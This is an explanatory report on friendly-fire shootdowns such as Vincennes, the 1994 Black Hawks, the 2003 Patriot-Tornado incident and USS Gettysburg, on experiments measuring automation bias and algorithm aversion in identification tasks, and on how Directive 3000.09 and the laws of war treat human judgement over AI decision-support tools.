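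A US radar aircraft was controlling the area, and its crew had been in contact with the helicopters earlier in the flight. A warning from the crew, a common set of codes, or a slower and closer visual check could have stopped the attack. The helicopters belonged to the Army and the fighters to the Air Force, and the organisation that was supposed to coordinate them had let them follow different procedures. The pilots already knew where the helicopters were, and better radar data would only have made that location more precise.

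### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system for defence against aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at them. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply.

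In this case, unlike the others, the computer itself suggested the wrong category. It identified anti-radiation missiles mainly by their flight profile and lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent to land. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

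The battery could make the encrypted Mode 4 IFF challenge but did not have the codes for Mode 1, which every coalition aircraft was using. The Tornado's own IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew had to know about the fault to follow it. Loading the Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode, which a complete power failure would have prevented.

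The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, and the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought seeing the wider air picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to fire early and trust the system. A short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

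US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes. It recommended better coordination of airspace. The commander who reviewed its work also recommended that an air traffic or air-defence authority check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado warn its aircrew of every kind of IFF failure. The check after take-off would also catch a fault in the ground equipment, since it requires the equipment on both the aircraft and the ground to work.

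In the same war, a Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The British inquiry covered only the Tornado, so its findings about IFF and communications may not apply to White's case.

### The losses of 2026

The most recent cases cannot yet support a comparison because explanations of their causes are still preliminary or unpublished. Three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and an F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. US forces were using Maven and other AI tools in the war, but that is no reason to infer that AI contributed to these losses. Software that helps a headquarters choose ground targets is not necessarily connected to the equipment that identifies aircraft for an air-defence crew.

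Early accounts can leave out much of what happened, as in the Gettysburg case. In its first statement, Central Command mentioned only the jet that the cruiser had shot down. The public learned the full sequence, including the second missile and the third jet, after the Navy released its investigation.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | What the system showed | What the people firing believed | What could have stopped the shot |
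|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian-compatible IFF reply, and a stray military reply | An Iranian F-14 was descending to attack | A display of rising or falling altitude, or a check on the altitude report |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Two slow contacts with no consistent friendly reply | They were Iraqi helicopters | Matching IFF codes, a warning from the radar aircraft or a better visual check |
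| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and no IFF reply | A missile was attacking the battery | Narrower criteria, a link to the wider picture, working IFF or a short delay |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two unknown contacts on the cruiser, with friendly symbols on a display elsewhere | They were Houthi missiles, and the friendly jets had landed | Knowledge of the IFF fault and the return plan, or an order from the admiral's staff |

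IFF was missing or misleading in all four cases, for different reasons: a reply from the wrong aircraft, the wrong code, a broken transponder, and faults aboard the interrogating ship. The last three look much alike to the operator. In at least three cases, crews also expected an attack, which made the lack of a reply seem more suspicious than it was.

Writers on these accidents often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Eyer uses the image for Gettysburg, and The Cove, an Australian Army publication, uses it for the Tornado. The comparison helps show that no single cause was enough, but it can make such accidents seem rarer than they are if readers assume the holes are independent. If Eyer is right about Gettysburg, one software fault caused several of the holes at once.

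### What better fusion would have fixed, and what it would have hidden

Better fusion would have helped most on Gettysburg. Software that correctly matched IFF replies and Link 16 position messages to radar tracks would have labelled the jets as friendly. Measurements from other ships could also have maintained the tracks during the helicopter landing. The gap in tracking matters because a jet flying at 250 knots covers nearly 40 km in five minutes. When several jets are returning together, a computer that detects an aircraft after such a gap may not be able to tell which jet it is, or whether it is one of them at all.

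On Vincennes, better fusion would have corrected only one of the two mistakes, the F-14 identification, and perhaps not immediately. The stray reply arrived while the airliner was still close to the airfield, so a program that compared positions might also have accepted it. But the program could have kept challenging the airliner as it flew away and shown the crew that the F-14 code was no longer coming from the airliner's position. Fusion would not have corrected the altitude report, because the system already had the right altitude.

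In the Tornado case, the battery mainly needed a data link. With one, its crew could have seen from the Tornado's earlier track that it was returning with other coalition aircraft. On Gettysburg, data fusion would not have shown the crew when to expect the jets unless someone had entered the return plan, and it could not have made the battle watch captain give an order.

A more unified picture could also have hidden useful warnings. The legal officer noticed the mistake because the friendly symbols contradicted what others were saying about the contact. Gettysburg was the air defence commander, so a network might well give its labels priority. If the cruiser's label had replaced the friendly one throughout the group, all the displays would have agreed and the officer would have seen no contradiction. Similarly, the frigate Sides could judge the airliner differently from Vincennes because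 its crew had formed their own view.

Combining evidence into one label can also hide how weak the evidence is. A display shows the same "F-14" label whether the identification rests on one stray reply or on ten minutes of consistent observation. An officer who could see "one Mode II reply, not repeated" beside the label would have a reason to doubt it.

Good fusion may conceal broken equipment. If a ship's IFF fails but the network supplies most of the identities from other sources, the display will look normal. The crew may discover the failure only when they meet an aircraft that no other unit has identified. Air Force Times quotes the Gettysburg investigators on the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. A system that was better at filling in missing data would have made that belief easier to hold, unless it also showed which of its sources had failed.

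### Why these cases are not evidence about machine learning

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists both Patriot shootdowns, and the articles it collects include The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). But the Patriot computer misclassified the Tornado using criteria that people had programmed. The pilots over Iraq identified the helicopters by eye, and people aboard Vincennes supplied the F-14 label and the false altitude. On Gettysburg, the known technical faults were in IFF, data links and the software that connected them. Aegis now uses some machine learning to filter radar noise, but no published finding attributes the Gettysburg shootdown to a learned component.

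The cases therefore can't show how often a learned classifier would make such mistakes, or whether it would make fewer than people do. A model trained on recordings of ordinary coalition flights might have recognized the Tornado as a jet descending to its base, but one trained on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, with few examples of friendly jets whose IFF had failed, might have made the same mistake as the fixed rules. Engineers could read Patriot's criteria and narrow them to fit Iraqi missiles. To correct a learned model, they would have to find or create suitable examples, retrain it and test whether it had become worse at recognizing real attacks.

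These are also cases that people investigated because something went wrong, so they don't show how many times the same systems helped a crew hold fire or stop a real missile. The Houthis tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown. To estimate an error rate, analysts would need the number of friendly aircraft that crews identified correctly in similar conditions, including those they nearly fired at. That count would include the third Super Hornet, which the public knows about only because the cruiser had already fired at two others.

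## When do operators trust these systems too much or too little?

A Patriot crew in 2003 accepted a wrong label from their computer, and the crew of Vincennes in 1988 acted against accurate data on their consoles. Researchers classify such mistakes by what the machine did and how the person responded. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly jet that the software has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a watch team overlooks a drone that the software never flagged. Both are forms of automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from a machine.

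How much an operator should rely on a machine depends on how reliable it is at that moment. Suppose an operator labels aircraft as friendly or hostile with 80% accuracy, a classifier does so with 95% accuracy, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the classifier is right in 83% of cases, so the operator should usually accept its label. If an unfamiliar type of aircraft cuts the classifier's accuracy to 60%, it is right in only 27% of disagreements, and the operator should usually overrule it. Calibrated trust means switching between these responses as the classifier's accuracy changes. This is hard because the display may look the same in both situations, and a learned model's confidence scores may stay high when its accuracy falls, as the radar tests on the Chinese coast showed.

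### How reliance grows and skill fades

People tend to check a machine less once it has proved reliable. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

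Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. One possible reason is that people checking a consistently accurate system rarely find a fault. Suppose a planner reviews 20 machine-written plans a shift. If 97% of the plans are viable, a faulty one turns up about every two shifts, which may be often enough to keep the planner looking. If 99.9% are viable, a faulty plan turns up about once in 50 shifts, so the planner may check carefully for weeks and find nothing.

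Time pressure adds to the problem because accepting a recommendation may take one action, while rejecting it means finding a reason and usually an alternative. In the laboratory study *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people were more likely to seek automated help on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, although unreliable help could hinder them. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises a similar concern that a fighter pilot supervising drones might overlook an airliner wrongly tagged as a threat if a drone rapidly sent the pilot a list of targets.

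Long monitoring also makes people worse at stepping in. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of what had gone wrong with its crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he answers that nobody should expect people to sustain that vigilance. He adds that operators who mostly watch a machine gradually lose basic skills and take longer to notice a problem and regain control.

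Automating more of a task may improve routine work while making failures worse. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Onnasch and colleagues. As machines took over more of a task, people's workload fell and their routine performance improved, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

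### The aircraft-identification experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people rely on advice in a military identification task. They studied 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

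People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

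However, the curve measures how often people switched answers, and switching from a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of advice. The low rate among people with the most background could reflect good judgement or too much distrust. It also comes from few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. People switched most often when the source was described as a well-tested human analyst, but when it was described as still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human.

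In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
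| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Their rate of 3.9% and the public's 9.0% look low partly because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in roughly half of those. The adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are better estimates of how often each group follows the AI when it is wrong.

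Both groups seem to have rejected correct advice about equally often, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. But the rejections probably include cases where cadets were already right. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 trials. The paper reports 516, so Kahn and colleagues apparently kept the trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who correctly identified a jet, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would therefore count as rejecting the advice.

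The result changes under a rough correction that assumes the advice was right in half the trials and people's first answers were as accurate as during practice. The cadets would have received correct advice after a wrong first answer about 59 times and switched about 29 times, or in half the cases. The public would have had about 382 such cases and switched in 78, or a fifth. On this estimate, the cadets were better both at resisting bad advice and at accepting good advice. The figures are uncertain because the paper doesn't report how many suggestions were right, and time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than during practice.

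The comparison also can't show that military training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, who therefore had more exposure to AI tools. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing between two answers, which gave them more reason to defer to any adviser. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but not for every difference between cadets and civilians. Cadets are not serving officers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

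The task had other limits. It couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no suggestion had no chance to change their answer. No one would die if a participant answered wrongly. Ten rounds with an adviser that was wrong about half the time also can't reproduce the trust that builds over months with a reliable system.

### Experiments with serving personnel and naval tasks

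A much larger experiment found that military personnel trusted AI too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI targeting system and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

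The approval rates show which source people preferred, but they can't on their own show whether that preference led to better decisions, because refusing a strike is the right choice if the target is wrong. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The finding contrasts with some accounts of the war in Gaza. A passage from the study, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), mentions reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the error rate depended more on the commanders' choice than on how much each operator trusted the software.

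In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports no significant effect of the software in either direction. The scenes were simple, and participants felt confident in what they could see for themselves. A ship's crew can seldom judge a target by sight, because it usually appears as a symbol on a display.

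Naval searches for undersea threats are closer to the long watches that worried the Army general. Operators inspect sonar images of the sea floor and may find no threat in a whole dataset. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of software that marks possible targets, notes that these searches often happen during sustained operations, when a lapse in attention can be deadly. A test on rested volunteers could therefore miss a problem that appears late in a night watch.

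Explanations can help people judge advice, but they take time to read. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), experienced mariners supervising software that steers a ship away from collisions found it useful to see why it had chosen one manoeuvre over another. The researchers warn that such explanations could overload operators with information, and suggest giving them only when the operator asks.

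A model described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* helps explain why these results differ. In the model, reliance depends on how reliable the aid is, how hard the problem is, how well the operator can understand what the aid is doing, and whether the aid only describes the situation or also recommends an action. The Australian scenes were easy and the Israeli strike decisions were hard, so neither experiment can give a general rate of over-trust or under-trust for military personnel.

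### How Patriot and Aegis crews learned to rely on their systems

An organisation can also build too much or too little trust into its procedures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Center for Security and Emerging Technology report, compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire unless a person stops them, but the services taught their crews to use these functions differently.

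| | Patriot before the 2003 shootdowns | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | The Navy preferred decisions by people |
| Staffing and experience | The Army had reduced its crews' experience after 1991 | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when automatic functions are on |
| Training | Rote drills that taught crews to engage early and trust the system | Warnings that equipment may fail, with responsibility placed on the watch team |

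Hawley explains how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Patriot's designers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where a wrong classification is much more likely. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot had used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Army became overconfident in it and then gave crews less training. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the known problems of automated air defence, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

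Requiring a person's approval was not enough to prevent these mistakes. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even when a person presses the button.

An extra human step can also fail if people forget what mode the machine is in. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the system fired. When radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the US Navy fighter.

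The Air Force then overcorrected by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval in time. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. He also warns that in a mass missile attack, operators who trust the automation too little and control it too closely could be overwhelmed.

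The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat as a case of bias against the machine. The official inquiry supports the narrower conclusion that the crew misread accurate data under stress, not that they disbelieved correct advice.

Doctrine that favours human decisions can still contain a dangerous rule. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to check a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual told crews that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". When faulty equipment prevents many friendly aircraft from replying, this rule would lead a crew to treat them as enemies, even if the crew did not trust automation too much.

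The comparison of Patriot and Aegis shows that doctrine and training affect how crews use similar technology. But it covers only a few accidents and does not count each service's correct decisions, so it can't establish which approach is safer.

### How much can people check?

Planning tools also produce advice much faster than people can read it. During DASH 2, one company's software produced about 6,000 proposals in an hour. Checking them at one minute each would take 100 hours, so a commander would need 100 officers to keep up. In practice, staff would look only at the proposals the software ranked highest.

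Suppose an officer receives only the top plan for each of 20 problems, and each plan independently has a 97% chance of being viable, which matches the best tool's score in DASH 3. The chance that all 20 are viable is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If the officer checks each plan for a minute and catches 80% of the faulty ones, the chance that no faulty plan gets through rises to 89%. If the officer hurries and catches only half, that chance is 74%.

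Real faults may not be independent, since one wrong weather forecast could spoil many plans at once. The chance of a completely sound batch would then be higher than 54% for the same average error rate, but a bad batch would contain more faulty plans. Checking a few plans at random would usually find nothing wrong, which could encourage staff to stop checking before a bad batch arrived.

Careful checking also leads people to reject some good plans. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and that checkers catch 80% of the faulty plans but wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. They would correctly reject 24 plans and wrongly reject about 49, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken. A commander who sees mostly false objections may press the staff to object less, even though one of the 24 correct rejections might have saved an aircraft. This pressure grows as the software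 improves, because fewer plans are faulty and a larger share of the objections are mistaken.

### Does training solve the problem?

The argument for training is that people can learn when a machine is likely to be wrong. The cadets' results are consistent with this, and bad advice reduced accuracy over a third less among the very experienced radiologists than among the inexperienced ones. Preparation for a particular system also helps. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) tested 60 people on a simulated surveillance mission with an AI partner. Some read about the AI beforehand, some practised with it, and some had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the unprepared one. Those who practised were more willing to take risks and experiment, but felt they understood the AI's internal processes less well. The researchers recommend combining documentation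 with practice.

Hawley also thinks crews need much more expertise, gained through practice on hard cases. But he has become less optimistic about what training can achieve. Simulators can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene, and the Army moves soldiers to other jobs before they become fully proficient. The Army changed its training after 2003 to include cases like the shootdowns and to teach crews to question the computer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

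General experience doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. *Algorithm aversion* quotes a 2019 paper that found professional forecasters relied less on algorithms than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experience can therefore lead people to trust either a familiar machine or their own judgement too much.

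Another objection is that training makes operators responsible for problems that others created. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot disasters to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. It makes the same argument about the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

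Tempo also limits how much training can help. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper as saying that people will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. But if the software takes ten seconds and a proper check takes a minute, the check becomes the slowest step, and anyone who wants to go faster will try to shorten it. Kahn and colleagues are hopeful about training, but agree that procedures could cause bad results if they require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Even an officer who judges the system's accuracy correctly could then rely on it too much by following orders.

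The evidence for training is strongest where people can check the advice for themselves. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because participants couldn't see enough of the aircraft to check it. An air-defence crew facing an unanswered IFF challenge often can't check the advice either, and knowing more about AI won't help them work out whether the transponder is broken. Training could teach them to ask for other evidence, but someone still has to supply it early enough for them to use.

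## What do law and policy require of human judgement?

The best-known US rules on human judgement were written for weapons that can choose their own targets. Those rules may not cover software that only ranks contacts or drafts plans, even when a commander relies on it to decide what to attack. The laws of war apply in both cases. They bind the people who plan and order attacks, but they set no standards for the software.

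### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the US rules and classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Designers of both must ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

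The directive covers some advisory functions. A semi-autonomous weapon system may identify potential targets, point them out to operators and prioritise selected targets, as long as an operator decides which to engage. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which includes a weapon and the equipment, people and services it needs to work self-sufficiently.

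That definition doesn't make clear which programs it covers. A threat-ranking program built into Aegis is presumably part of a weapon system, and so is CEC when its radar data guide a missile. A program at a headquarters that proposes a target to a staff officer, who then sends an order to a ship, probably isn't. The same model could therefore be covered on a cruiser but exempt ashore, even with the same error rate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. It adds that autonomy may come to lie mainly in the network that connects weapons, which would make any policy built around individual weapon systems harder to apply.

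The line between the two kinds of weapon also depends on data fusion. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of aircraft does not. On a warship, the operator selects a track. If the system then swaps that track with another, the weapon will engage an aircraft that nobody selected, even though the operator followed the directive.

Covered systems must have displays that trained operators can easily understand, clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The services must test the systems against realistic opponents, test later changes, watch for changes in operating conditions and certify that operators have had suitable training. Better status feedback might have warned Gettysburg's watch about the IFF fault, and a clearer procedure might have stopped the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to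 "ready" without expecting them to fire. However, the 2023 directive was already in force when Gettysburg sailed, and Aegis presumably falls under it, so the requirement alone did not give the crew a display they could rely on.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, if they are intended for use against equipment and not people. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description. Because the exemption depends on intended use, a mode meant to shoot down missiles could remain exempt even if it sometimes misclassifies a crewed jet as a missile, as Patriot's software did in 2003.

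The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard Law School clinic urged the department to limit such waivers. They also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Officials and journalists often describe the directive as requiring a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and it provides for weapons that select targets after activation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) states that the requirement for human judgement does not mean a human must be in the loop, and its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy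 does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The official may have been describing current practice, which the department could change without violating the directive.

The department's 2020 ethical principles cover all its AI, including advisory software outside the directive. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means, among other things, that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources. These principles are broad, and the department does not apply them consistently. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 GAO report in which officials acknowledged that AI projects don't always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition.

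The directive is due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there had been no public report of a new version. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, but that notice need not be public.

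### What the laws of war require

Three duties apply to an attack whatever tools the attacker uses. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

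The main written source is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. For operations at sea or in the air, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions", which lawyers usually read as slightly less demanding than "everything feasible".

These duties protect civilians and others who are not taking part in the fighting, but not a force's own pilots. Vincennes's attack on an airliner therefore raises questions under the law of distinction that Gettysburg's attack on a US Navy jet does not. Friendly pilots depend for protection on rules of engagement, military discipline and policies such as Directive 3000.09, whose definition of an "unintended engagement" includes force against anyone the commander did not mean to target.

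Suppose a destroyer in a busy strait holds a fused track of an approaching aircraft, which its software labels "80% hostile". The aircraft does not answer IFF and could be within weapons range in four minutes. If the captain fires, the legal test is whether a reasonable commander would have believed the aircraft was a military objective, given the information available and the checks possible at the time. The law sets no percentage above which the captain may fire.

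In four minutes, the crew can call the aircraft on civilian and military emergency frequencies, compare its path with airways and flight schedules, and see whether it is climbing or descending. They can also ask what evidence the label is based on, and whether another ship has identified the aircraft with its own sensors or only received the same label. If the evidence is one unanswered IFF challenge, the 80% figure greatly overstates what the captain knows.

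The captain also needs to know what the 80% means, because a classifier's score can greatly overstate the danger in peacetime traffic. A captain who had been told this would find it hard to defend firing on the score alone. A captain who had not been told might have a better defence, but the navy would then find it harder to defend supplying the display without an explanation. The duty of precaution covers people who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out, so it arguably extends to staff who decide how a crew will use such a tool.

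If the contact instead appears to be a missile 40 seconds away, the crew may have time for only one check. The law allows for this because it requires only what is practicable in the circumstances.

A headquarters that plans to strike a building tomorrow has far less excuse for failing to verify the target. Its staff can check the date of the images, order new ones and ask whether the use of the site has changed. NOTUS reports that the US strike on the girls' school in Minab hit a building labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Software that writes a plan in seconds also makes it harder to argue that there was no time to check. Planners can sometimes rightly argue that a mobile missile launcher could leave while they verify it, but that argument doesn't apply to a building.

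Proportionality is harder to automate. Software can estimate how many civilians are likely to be near a target, but whether five expected deaths would be excessive depends on how much the target matters at that point in the campaign. A program can only weigh deaths against the target's importance by applying a ratio that someone has chosen. If nobody reviews that ratio for the particular attack, the judgement was made earlier by someone who knew nothing about the attack.

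### Who is responsible for a bad recommendation

A commander is responsible for the attacks they order. They can also be criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish. Neither rule is well suited to an honest mistake that began in software. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an officer who reasonably believed a false label from the software would usually not have committed one. The software is not a subordinate whom a court could punish. The state remains responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, but the people harmed may find it hard to prove what the software showed or why.

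The defence official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This identifies who must answer for a decision, but not how much they must check before making it. An operator could be formally responsible while having ten seconds per target and no access to the underlying evidence.

Legal scholars have concentrated on the risk that decision-support tools can turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo's work on targeting among these warnings. Some of these scholars think this could undermine compliance with humanitarian law. Kahn and colleagues respond that critics often blame the technology for human error, but they make an exception for procedures that tell operators to carry out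 recommendations without thinking critically. The two views overlap, because a commander who sets a quota of 100 approvals an hour has in practice created such a procedure, even if the manual tells operators to use their judgement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of armed conflict, argues that because these laws are addressed to people, decision-support tools should help people make the legal judgements, not replace them. That position still leaves room to rely on software. If a tool were better than the crew at spotting a civilian aircraft, the duty to take feasible precautions could be a reason to use it.

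### International principles and drafts

Governments have also agreed several texts on military AI since 2021. Most cover advisory software, but few of them bind anyone.

| Text | Does it cover advisory software? | Is it binding? | What it asks of the people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Yes, through the people who act on the advice | Yes, on states and individuals | Verify targets and take precautions |
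| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023) | Only within a weapon system | Within the US Department of Defense | Have suitable training and exercise appropriate judgement |
| JSP 936 (UK, 2024) | Yes | Within the UK Ministry of Defence | Understand the systems and their outputs |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | A political commitment by members | Use appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility |
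| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No | Train to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias |
| REAIM documents (2023–2026) | Yes | No | Keep people responsible and appropriately involved |
| UN expert group's draft (May 2025) | No, only autonomous weapons | No | Detect, correct or mitigate automation bias |

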